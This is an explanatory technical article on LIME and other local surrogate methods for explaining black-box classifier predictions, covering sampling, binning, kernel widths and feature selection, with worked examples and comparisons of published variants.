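# Local explanations of black-box classifiers: how surrogate models find the features behind a decision, and what they leave unseen

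## What it means to explain one prediction of a black-box classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph "cat". Most classifiers compute a number for every category, often a probability, and return the category with the highest number. The number for a chosen category is called the class score and is written f(x), where x is the input and f is the entire calculation from input to score. The pieces of information that make up x are its features, such as a patient's age, the number of times a word occurs in an email, or the brightness of a pixel.

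A local explanation gives the reason a classifier assigned a particular input its score or label. It is usually a short list of features, each with an attribution, which is a number for how much that feature contributed to this one prediction. One popular group of methods produces such lists without examining the classifier's internals. These methods alter the input in many ways, record the classifier's score for each altered copy, and fit a simple model, such as a short weighted sum, to those scores. This model is called a local surrogate, and its few parameters serve as the explanation.

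### Why printing the model is not enough

Some classifiers are simple enough to understand without a surrogate model. Anyone can work out the score of a linear model with five features on paper by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A small decision tree is also easy to follow, because it consists of a handful of yes-or-no questions.

A neural network passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies it by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear function. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. Anyone who has the model file can read all the weights, but no single weight gives the effect of a feature such as "headache", because what each weight does to the score depends on many other weights and on the input. Random forests, which pool the votes of many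 decision trees, are also hard to interpret, because a person can read each tree but can't follow how a thousand of them combine.

A black-box classifier is a model f that people can query for labels or class scores, but whose workings are unavailable or too complex to read. Sometimes they are unavailable because the model's owner only lets outsiders send inputs and receive scores.

One response is to train only models that people can read, which researchers call interpretability by design. The alternative is to explain a black-box model after it has been trained (post hoc). Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a trade-off between the two. A readable model can be explained exactly but may predict less accurately, while a post hoc explanation leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged but is only an approximation.

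The line between the two is not sharp. A reader can inspect a linear model with hundreds of weights and still not understand it, and Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short trees, if for anything. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain that people who recommend simple models rarely state what a reader may conclude from one. They also show that the best possible linear model can put a large weight on a feature with no statistical connection to what it predicts. Even a readable model therefore needs interpreting, which matters especially for surrogate methods because a surrogate is itself a simple model.

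### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset. Permutation feature importance, a typical example, shuffles the values of one feature among the test cases, measures how much the accuracy falls, and repeats this for every feature. The result is one ranking of the features for the entire model.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses a small example to show that ranking features over a whole dataset can hide which ones matter for a single point. Points on a plane belong to the positive class if they lie inside a right-angled triangle. Over the full dataset, the two coordinates are equally important. They are also equally important for a point near the slanted side, but near either of the other two sides the classification depends almost completely on one coordinate.

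Baehrens and colleagues' second example uses 150 irises of three species. They trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two and then explained its decision for each flower. Petal size mattered most in rejecting both other species, *setosa* because its petals are smaller than *versicolor*'s and *virginica* because its petals are larger. A global ranking would correctly put petal size first, but it would not show whether the classifier rejected a particular flower because its petals were too small or too large.

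### The flu example

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), still the best-known surrogate method, and illustrated it with an often-repeated example. A model predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME returns three items from the record: sneezing and headache, which count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue", which counts against it. Even a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can use medical knowledge to judge whether these are sensible grounds for the diagnosis.

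The list includes evidence against the model's prediction. The model predicted flu even though the patient had no fatigue, and a doctor may well think the lack of fatigue should have carried more weight.

The list also describes the model, not the illness. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class to be predicted. A model that exploits this correlation will do well in testing, and a faithful explanation of its predictions will include the ID number. That explanation would be correct about the model, even though no doctor would accept an ID number as a reason for a diagnosis.

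It is harder to say in general what makes an explanation correct. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features, such as pixels or words, that a person can make sense of and that "have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". Most of the difficulty is in defining "contributed". Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME ought to highlight, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance. That seems right about the flu example, which gives no criterion for calling the weight for headache wrong. The formal part of the LIME paper does set a limited standard, which is agreement with f.

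### The general objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x, written ξ(x), as follows:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The black box is f, and f(x) is its score for one class. If there are several classes, each has a separate explanation. Molnar's chapter *LIME* shows a photograph of bread in a bowl. An image classifier gave "bagel" a probability of 0.77 and "strawberry" 0.04. LIME produces one map of the picture for "bagel" and another for "strawberry", and both explain the same output.

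The surrogate, g, does not have to use the same features as f. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while g works on an interpretable representation, a set of parts that a person understands, each marked as present (1) or absent (0). In the patient's case, the parts are the entries in the record.

The surrogate g is chosen from a family of models G, such as all linear models or all decision trees. The choice of G determines the form of the explanation before the first query. For example, a linear g over single symptoms can give headache a weight, but it cannot express that headache counts only in patients who also sneeze. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), most work on improving LIME has focused on the choice of surrogate.

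The term π_x measures closeness to x. It makes the explanation local by giving each altered copy of the input a weight, which is high if the copy resembles x and low if it does not. A copy of the patient's record that lacks one symptom should influence the explanation more than a copy that lacks most of them.

L measures how unfaithful g is to f. It sums the differences between the two models' outputs over the altered copies, weighting each difference by π_x. When L is small, g has high fidelity near x, meaning it gives nearly the same scores there as the black box. Elsewhere g may be badly wrong with little effect on L. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this because it is very hard to find a readable surrogate that is faithful to a complex model everywhere. They also concede that f may be so irregular, even close to x, that no linear g fits it well.

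Finally, Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, which can be the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. Adding weights can lower L by letting the surrogate follow f more closely, but it raises Ω(g) and makes the surrogate harder to read. Molnar notes that in practice LIME minimises only L, and the user fixes the complexity in advance by choosing how many features may appear. A list of three symptoms is therefore no evidence that the model relied on only three, because the user may have set the limit at three.

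The formula does not depend on whether the patient has flu, or on whether sneezing and flu go together in the population, so a surrogate can match f perfectly around one patient even when f is wrong about that patient. The formula also leaves the choice of G, π_x and Ω to the analyst, so two analysts can get different explanations of the same prediction without either miscalculating.

LIME is still widely used despite these limitations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) found 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. It also sorts the known complaints about LIME into five groups, including surrogates that match the model poorly and explanations that change from one run to the next.

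### Forerunners

Before LIME, Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient of the class probability at x to explain single predictions of an arbitrary classifier. The gradient lists the rate at which the probability changes as each feature increases slightly. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and a large entry means that the probability is sensitive to the feature.

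Many classifiers return only a label, and a label has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues therefore built an imitation of the classifier and used the imitation's gradient as the explanation. They gave the training points the classifier's own labels, estimated the probability of each class at any location from the labels of nearby points, and chose the neighborhood size that made the imitation disagree with the classifier least often. In the iris experiment, the best imitation disagreed in 3% of cases.

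This is already a surrogate method, but it uses one surrogate to imitate the classifier over the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new g around each input. Another weakness of gradients is that they are zero where the probability is flat, so a prediction made with complete certainty can have an empty explanation. Montavon and colleagues add that a gradient explains changes in the score, not the score itself. For a car detector, it shows what would make a picture more or less of a car, which is not quite the same as what makes it a car.

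In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed removing one feature at a time, by treating its value as unknown, and comparing the new prediction with the old. If the probability of flu drops sharply once the model no longer has the entry for sneezing, sneezing was important for this patient. The procedure is easy to understand and works with any classifier that returns probabilities. It fails when one feature can substitute for another. If either sneezing or headache is enough for the diagnosis, removing one of them changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant.

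### Two families of explanation

Gradients, feature removal and surrogates all describe how the score responds to changes in the input. They are mechanism-based explanations, which describe the operations the model applies to its input. Researchers can infer these operations from the model's behaviour or read them from its internals. A signal-based explanation identifies the component of the input that carries information about the output and that the model detects. The two kinds of explanation can identify different features for the same prediction, because a model may use one feature only to cancel noise in another.

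These labels are not a standard taxonomy. The nearest precedent is in Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), *Learning how to explain neural networks*, who separate explanations of the function (the operations that extract the output from the data) from explanations of the signal, and treat attribution as a third kind. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use "signal" more narrowly, for methods that observe what stimulates a network's neurons. They also note that the field has no widely adopted standard for interpretability.

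"Mechanism" needs even more care, because many researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for the study of a network's internal parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined it to distinguish his analysis of circuits inside networks from methods that highlight important pixels. They find four meanings in use today, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research on AI. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a strict definition, under which mechanistic work must engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. They exclude LIME because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs. LIME is still mechanism-based in the wider sense, since it approximates from the outside what f does to an input.

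## Breaking an instance into parts and sampling variants of it

LIME makes altered copies of an input by dividing it into parts and removing some of them in a way that leaves a version the classifier can still process. Both steps happen before LIME fits a surrogate, and they determine much of what the explanation can contain.

### Removing words and image patches

LIME represents the instance x as a list x′ with one entry for each part. Every entry is 1 because x contains all of its parts. To make a perturbed sample, LIME changes some of the ones to zeros, which gives a new list z′. The classifier cannot take z′ as input, so LIME converts it into an ordinary input z, such as a sentence or a photograph, and records the score f(z). The surrogate later has to predict f(z) from z′ alone.

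In a text, the parts are the distinct words. The review "good food, good service" has three parts, and a zero for "good" removes the word from both places. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) describes, LIME draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to the total equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. A text with 20 distinct words therefore loses exactly one of them in about 5% of the samples. LIME can leave a gap where a word was or, as in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), replace the word with a placeholder for an unknown word.

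In an image, the parts are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. A zero means that LIME paints over the patch. If r is a reference image that supplies the paint, patch j of the sample is

z_j = z′_j · x_j + (1 − z′_j) · r_j

so the sample keeps the original patch where z′_j is 1 and takes the reference patch where it is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues grey the patches out. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the software's default is to fill each patch with its own mean colour, and users can choose a fixed colour such as black instead.

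The image software also selects parts differently, flipping a fair coin for each patch, so a typical sample loses about half of the picture. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated in *GLIME* that with 20 patches, only about one sample in 50,000 keeps at least 19 of them. LIME therefore almost never tests an image that closely resembles the one it is explaining.

### Cutting table columns into ranges

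A classifier for tables expects a value in every column, so LIME can't simply delete one. It divides each numerical feature into ranges, or bins, and asks whether a sample falls into the same bin as the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure:

1. Take a reference dataset, which need not be the one that trained f. Cut each feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the values, and note the mean and standard deviation within each bin.
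2. Find the bin that contains the instance's value for each feature.
3. For a new sample, pick one of the four bins for each feature at random, all with equal probability.
4. Draw a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation that stops at the bin's edges.
5. Write 1 for every feature whose bin matches the instance's bin and 0 for every other feature.
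6. Query f on the drawn values and store the score. Repeat, by default 5,000 times.

In a text, a 1 means that the word is still there, but in a table it means only that the value lies in the same range as the original, since step 4 draws a new value in any case. The explanation is therefore given in terms of ranges. It might show that an age between 37 and 48 raised the score, but not that the age of 41 did. Samples also have little in common with the instance, because each feature has only a one-quarter probability of falling in the same range. With ten features, the average sample matches the instance on two or three.

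### What the choice of parts rules out

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a model that patches cannot explain, one that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro." The tone belongs to the whole picture, so painting over one patch leaves the rest sepia. LIME's regression will still give every patch a weight, but none of the weights will show that the model relied on the sepia tone. When the parts of a text are its distinct words, LIME also can't show that word order mattered, or that the first "good" in a review counted and the second did not.

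Even where patches are suitable in principle, the segmentation algorithm may draw them badly, because it groups pixels by similarity without identifying what the picture shows. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports poor patches in noisy images, where one object partly hides another, and on patterns such as zebra stripes. It lets the user draw the patches by hand, which helps with medical images but also lets the user's expectations influence the explanation. Knab and colleagues list a variant that uses Segment Anything, a large segmentation model, to find patches that people recognise as objects. They also describe a version of LIME for audio that uses the piano, vocals and drums as its parts.

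The colour used to hide patches also matters. Tan and colleagues point out that with a black reference image, LIME may miss important black pixels, because replacing black with black changes nothing. The default, which fills each patch with its mean colour, has the same weakness for patches of uniform colour, such as clear sky.

### How bins shape a tabular explanation

For tables, the sampling procedure uses the instance only to look up its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. Explanations are therefore stable inside a bin, but f may change considerably there, and a single surrogate cannot match it at every point.

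Crossing an edge can change everything. Suppose f is a linear model that multiplies some feature by λ, and the feature's values in the reference data are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with many samples, the surrogate's weight for this feature approaches

λ × (mean of the instance's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The four default bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance with the value 0.1 lies in the third bin and gets a weight of about 3.3λ. An instance with the value −0.1 lies in the second bin and gets about −3.3λ, although f gives almost the same output for both. The weight is correct as a comparison between the instance's range and the rest of the data, but a reader who takes it for the effect of the feature will conclude that this effect has reversed between the two instances.

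With five bins instead of four, both instances fall into a middle bin with a mean of 0. The other bins together also average 0, so the weight vanishes however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features, and nearly all the weights vanished when they added the fifth bin.

Bins can also make a distant effect in the model look local. Suppose a function of two features is positive in one box of the four-by-four grid and zero everywhere else, and the instance lies three boxes below that box in the same column. Samples that stay in the instance's column land in the positive box a quarter of the time, while samples in other columns never do. LIME therefore gives the column feature a positive weight, even though the function is flat around the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this artefact with a small regression tree. They expect it to be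 less visible in tables with many features, where such alignments are rarer.

Narrower bins, or none at all, reduce these effects. But narrower bins also make matches rarer, which leaves fewer samples for estimating what happens when a feature stays in its bin.

### Samples unlike anything in the training data

LIME samples each feature of a table separately, so the samples lose any correlation between features. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old who has only finished high school. LIME's explanation puts most of the weight on the low education level. That weight is based partly on samples of 24-year-olds with doctorates. The bank has hardly ever seen such applicants, so the model has little basis for scoring them. Sampling variants of texts and images also produces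 unrealistic inputs. Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and greying out parts of a photograph leaves patches that few training photographs have.

Restoring the correlations between features is not enough to make samples realistic. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took five numerical features from Adult, a dataset of US census records, and generated 5,000 variants of each of 250 people by adding Gaussian noise. With independent noise for each feature, 72.86% of the variants were physically impossible, for example because they had a negative capital gain. With noise that preserved the correlations, the figure was 73.20%. This is probably because capital gains and capital losses are zero for most people, so noise makes each negative about half the time and at least one negative in about three quarters of the variants. LIME's default bins avoid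 this failure because they end at the smallest and largest values in the data, but they still produce implausible combinations.

Whether unrealistic samples spoil an explanation depends on its purpose. The model's score for a 24-year-old with a doctorate may help show how f responds to hypothetical changes, but it should not influence an explanation of how f treats the bank's real customers. Burger makes the same distinction and also reports that, on the Adult data, changing the sampling method changed the surrogate's coefficients without comparably changing how well the surrogate matched f on new samples. A good match therefore does not show which sampling method gave the right explanation.

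### Filling gaps with plausible content

One remedy keeps LIME's zeros and ones but removes parts less crudely. For images, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposed LIME-G, which uses a generative model to fill the missing patches with synthetic content and otherwise works like LIME. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) takes the same approach with photorealistic fills.

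For text, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace the removed words. An earlier method had a language model paraphrase the whole sentence, which changed vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so nobody could tell which change had moved the score. LIME-LLM keeps the words marked 1 and replaces only those marked 0. It generates 20 samples per text, half with replacements meant to preserve the predicted label and half with replacements meant to flip it.

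Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts by checking whether it gave high attributions to the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. A perfect score is 1, and random attributions would score 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 for sentiment, 34% more than LIME, and 0.598 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, 135% more than LIME. The second score is still close to chance. More importantly, the test measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on odd cues would score badly.

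CALIME, the method of Cinquini and Guidotti, makes samples of tabular data more plausible by respecting causal relations between features. It first infers a causal graph from a reference dataset, showing which features influence others. It then learns the distribution of each feature that has no cause in the graph and trains a regression to predict every other feature from its causes. To create a sample, it redraws some of the features without causes in the graph and recalculates those that depend on them. If age influences education, for example, the education level can change only when the age changes.

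On a dataset of red wines, CALIME's samples were an average of 0.092 from the nearest real record, compared with 0.234 for LIME's. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in f's scores that the surrogate reproduces, rose from 0.489 with LIME to 0.683 with CALIME. On a banknote dataset, it barely changed, from 0.657 to 0.661. Cinquini and Guidotti calculated R² on each method's own samples, so part of the gain may come from CALIME's samples being more tightly clustered and therefore easier to fit. CALIME handles only continuous features, assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and takes at least ten times as long as LIME.

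### Sampling closer to the instance

GLIME, a framework by Tan and colleagues, addresses the problem that LIME's image samples are so far from the original image. LIME compensates by giving distant samples little weight, but at its default kernel width for images, 0.25, almost all the weights are close to zero. With 20 patches, a sample missing half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a sample missing one gets only about 10⁻⁷. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and pushes every attribution towards zero.

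GLIME builds the weighting into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width, and weights all samples equally. At σ = 1, a sample keeps about 73% of its patches on average. Tan and colleagues prove that this version approaches the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, but needs far fewer of them. Another version drops the reference image and adds a little Gaussian noise to the original. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference image, but the attributions then describe the effect of slightly changing a patch, much as a gradient does, rather than removing it.

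In tests on 100 photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 most important patches across repeated runs. At the default width, LIME's lists overlapped by only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with more than 2,000 samples, while both versions of GLIME became stable with 200 to 400. For the version that keeps or removes patches, this is weaker evidence than it appears, because at σ = 0.25 its formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999. Almost every sample would be the unaltered photograph, and explanations built from identical samples agree whether or not they are informative. In a separate study, ten participants rated how well explanations helped them understand the classifier's mistakes, and GLIME averaged 3.42 out of 5 against LIME's 2.33.

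GLIME still fixes its sampling distribution before the first query. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) instead uses the scores so far to choose further samples. It tracks how uncertain each of the surrogate's parameters is and favours samples near the instance that would most reduce that uncertainty.

### Sampling around the decision boundary

An instance can lie so far inside its class that all its near neighbours get the same label. Sampling around it then reveals little about what separates the classes. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposes sampling around the nearest part of the decision boundary, where f's label changes.

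They first showed the problem on two interlocking half-moons of points. LIME drew nearly parallel lines for three instances in different places, although the boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The lines followed the overall shape of the boundary, and features that mattered everywhere obscured those that mattered only locally. Burger found a related effect on the same kind of data in 2026. For instances on the boundary, the mean squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the model's was about twice as large close to the instance (0.109) as over the whole neighbourhood (0.054).

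The method of Laugel and colleagues searches in ever larger spheres around the instance until it finds a point with a different label. It then samples evenly within a ball around that point, which yields examples of both classes, and fits the surrogate to them. To compare methods, Laugel and colleagues drew new points around each test instance and measured how well the surrogate reproduced f's labels, with 1 as a perfect score:

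| Dataset | LIME | LIME with tuned kernel width | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning LIME's kernel width works almost as well as moving the samples on the half-moons dataset, but not on the four real datasets. This suggests that the location of the samples matters more on the real datasets than how LIME weights them.

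*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) locates the boundary more precisely. It generates 150 neighbours by adding slight noise to the instance. For each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the model's label, to find a point just across the boundary. A second attack starts from that point and returns to the original side. The two points bracket the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs, using the feature values themselves rather than bins.

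Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, and one of its variants had the highest R² in 16 of them. Its best variant had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.612 for CALIME and 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. ABLE differed much less from LIME and GLIME in stability. When the instance changed slightly, the overlap between the lists of top features was 0.90 to 0.93 for ABLE's variants, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. CALIME's overlap was only 0.435, although Cinquini and Guidotti had found it more stable than LIME when explanations involved more than four features.

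The difference in R² probably overstates ABLE's advantage. Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's neighbourhood is a small ball, where a simple model can fit the classifier more easily. Laugel and colleagues, by contrast, tested all their methods on the same points. Three of ABLE's four variants use attacks that need the model's gradients, which the owner of a black box may not provide. The fourth, which uses only queries, averaged an R² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

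## Fitting the weighted linear model and choosing its features

After sampling, LIME has a table in which each row holds a perturbed sample's zeros and ones and the classifier's score for that sample. LIME then weights the rows, fits a linear model to them and keeps a few of its features. Below, "weight" means a sample's influence on the fit, and "coefficient" means the number that multiplies a feature in the surrogate.

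### The kernel and the weighted loss

Ribeiro and colleagues give a sample z the weight

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the sample and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. The instance itself has distance 0 and weight 1. A sample at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and a sample twice as far away has about 0.02. With a small σ, only the closest samples influence the fit. With a very large σ, all samples count almost equally.

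The surrogate is a sum with one coefficient for each of the d parts of the instance:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's score when every part is absent. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared loss, which adds up the following term over all samples:

π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

An error on a sample with weight 0.02 adds a fiftieth as much to the loss as the same error on the instance. Because the loss squares the errors, one error of 0.2 adds as much as four errors of 0.1 at equal weight.

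Fitting the linear model is quick, and querying f takes most of the time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

### A worked example with two words

Suppose a review contains the words "not" and "bad", and a classifier scores how positive it is. Two words allow only four variants, so the fit can use each of them once. Let D² be the number of removed words, and let σ be about 1.20, so that each removal halves the weight. The least-squares fit then gives:

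| Words present | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.24 |
| neither | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Each coefficient is the difference between two weighted averages. The variants that contain "not" score (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.73 on average, and the variants without it score (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) / 0.75 = 0.30, so the coefficient of "not" is 0.43. The same calculation for "bad" gives 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13. This shortcut works because removing one word halves the weight whether or not the other word is present.

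The surrogate gives the full review 0.78, although the model gives it 0.9. No choice of coefficients could match all four scores. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the model's score by 0.6, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.5. The surrogate has only one number for "bad", so it has to average the two effects, and the kernel width decides how much each of them counts:

| Kernel width σ | Weight after one removal | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "bad" | Surrogate's score for the full review |
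|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 2.34 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.63 |

With a very narrow kernel, each coefficient approaches the drop in score from deleting that word alone from the full review, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for "not" and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for "bad". With equal weights, each coefficient is the word's average effect over all four variants, which is −0.05 for "bad". The coefficient for "bad" changes sign at a kernel width of about 2.34. Both signs are correct, since "bad" raises the score in this review but lowers it slightly on average over the variants. Someone who sees only the finished list of coefficients can't tell which of these effects the sign reflects.

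### Reading the sign and the size

A positive coefficient means the surrogate's score for the chosen class is higher when the part is present, and a negative one means it is lower. With only two classes, the explanation for the other class has the same coefficients with the signs reversed, because that class's score is 1 − f.

Each coefficient is in units of the class score. A coefficient of 0.43 for "not" means that variants with the word score 43 percentage points higher, on weighted average, than variants without it. LIME ranks features by importance using the absolute size of this difference, which is not the same as how much the prediction would change if the word were removed. Deleting "not" from this review lowers the model's score by 0.8, almost twice the coefficient.

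Nor do the coefficients have to account for the prediction. Together with the intercept they add up to 0.78, the surrogate's score, and leave 0.12 of the model's score unexplained. (Shapley values, a related kind of attribution, add up to the model's score by construction.)

According to *What does LIME really see in images?*, LIME usually highlights only the five image patches with the largest positive coefficients. Users can choose to show patches with negative coefficients in another colour, but the usual display shows only the evidence for the class.

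### Cutting the list down to K features

A surrogate for a long review may have hundreds of coefficients, so Ribeiro and colleagues let the user limit it to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would mean fitting a model to every subset of that size, and a text with 35 distinct words has about 184 million subsets of 10 words.

Their shortcut, K-Lasso, starts with the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty to the loss:

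λ · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

If λ is large enough, every coefficient is exactly zero. As λ falls, features enter the model one after another, and this sequence is the Lasso path. K-Lasso follows the path until K features have nonzero coefficients. It then drops the penalty and refits the model with those K features by weighted least squares.

The two-word review shows why the second fit is necessary. With weights that halve at each removal, the penalty reduces both coefficients by λ until they reach zero. "Not" enters when λ falls to 0.43, and "bad" enters at 0.13. If K is 1, K-Lasso stops just before "bad" enters, when the penalty has shrunk the coefficient of "not" to 0.30. The second fit restores it to 0.43. The explanation contains only "not", although deleting "bad" would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.4.

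There are other ways to choose the features. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* describes two alternatives to the Lasso path:

- Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, until it has K.
- The "highest weights" option fits all the features at once and keeps the K with the largest absolute coefficients.

Both use ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. On its automatic setting, the package uses forward selection for up to six features and picks those with the largest coefficients for more than six. This setting therefore never uses the K-Lasso of the original paper. The documentation of the Python version of LIME also lists forward selection and the Lasso path as separate options.

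For tabular data with LIME's default bins, the three methods should select the same features if there are enough samples. LIME draws each feature independently, and each has the same chance of matching the instance, so the feature with the largest coefficient also improves the fit most and enters the Lasso path first.

In texts, the methods can choose different words. LIME first draws how many words to remove, so words tend to survive together, with a correlation of about 1/3 in a long text. Suppose two words each add 0.3 to the score, a third subtracts 0.35, and the rest have no effect, with K = 2 and all samples weighted equally. K-Lasso picks the two positive words and leaves out the negative one, even though it has the strongest effect. Samples that contain the negative word also tend to contain the positive ones, which hides much of its effect when the Lasso compares the words at the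 start of the path. Forward selection and "highest weights" both keep the negative word and one of the positive words. Their pair reproduces about 66% of the variation in the scores, compared with 54% for K-Lasso's pair.

The second fit doesn't correct a poor selection. In this example, it gives the two positive words coefficients of 0.21 instead of 0.3 because they absorb part of the effect of the omitted negative word. A word's coefficient in a short list can therefore differ from its coefficient in the full model.

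### Which kernel width the software uses

The meaning of the kernel width depends on how distance is measured, and LIME measures distance differently for tables than for texts and images. The studies below write the kernel as exp(−D²/2ν²), so their width ν equals σ/√2.

For tables, D² is the number of features in which a sample falls outside the instance's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. A sample that matches the instance in every feature has weight 1, while the most distant possible sample, which matches in none, still has weight exp(−d/(1.5d)), or about 0.51, however many features there are. Since LIME draws these samples from the range of the whole dataset, a default explanation of a table row is much less local than the method's name implies.

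For texts and images, D is the cosine distance between the sample's list of zeros and ones and a list of all ones, and the default width is ν = 0.25. The weight then depends only on the share of parts removed. It is about 0.50 when half are gone and 0.14 when three quarters are. (The code for texts multiplies both the distance and the width by 100, so the default appears there as 25.) Tan and colleagues also use a width of 0.25, but they take the number of missing patches as the squared distance, which gives an image missing ten of its 20 patches a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The cosine distance gives that image a weight of 0.50, so their account of why LIME's weights vanish does not apply to software that uses the cosine distance.

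The choice of distance also affects the coefficients for the two-word review. Under the cosine distance and the default width, a variant with one word missing has a weight of 0.50, but the empty text has a weight of only 0.0003. If the fit again uses each variant once, the coefficients are about 0.80 and 0.50, the same as for the very narrow kernel in the table.

### How much the width matters

Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, tested the kernel width on simulated data where the right answer was known. In one dataset, one feature had a wave-shaped effect on the target and the other was pure noise. Kopper trained a random forest on it and explained a prediction on a falling stretch of the wave. At a width of 0.08, the surrogate's slope was −4.5, which matched the forest's behaviour there. At a width of 2, the slope was 0.64, which had the wrong sign for this instance because the surrogate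 summarised the whole wave. Widths of 0.5 and 1 also gave nearly global lines. Kopper describes the default width in the R version as the square root of the number of features, which would be about 1.4 for this dataset.

In a second simulation, the model's score rose with a slope of 5 until the feature reached 5 and was flat after that. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Above that range, the coefficient drifted towards 2.5, the average of the two slopes. Below it, the coefficient varied wildly over 100 repeated fits because too few samples had any weight. When the model's behaviour was more complicated, the range of usable widths narrowed. When the model was linear everywhere, any width worked unless it was tiny.

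Kopper advises using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients. Finding that width requires repeated runs, and it can differ from one instance to the next. Choosing the width with the lowest weighted loss would not work, because a kernel narrow enough to cover only the instance gives an almost perfect but uninformative fit.

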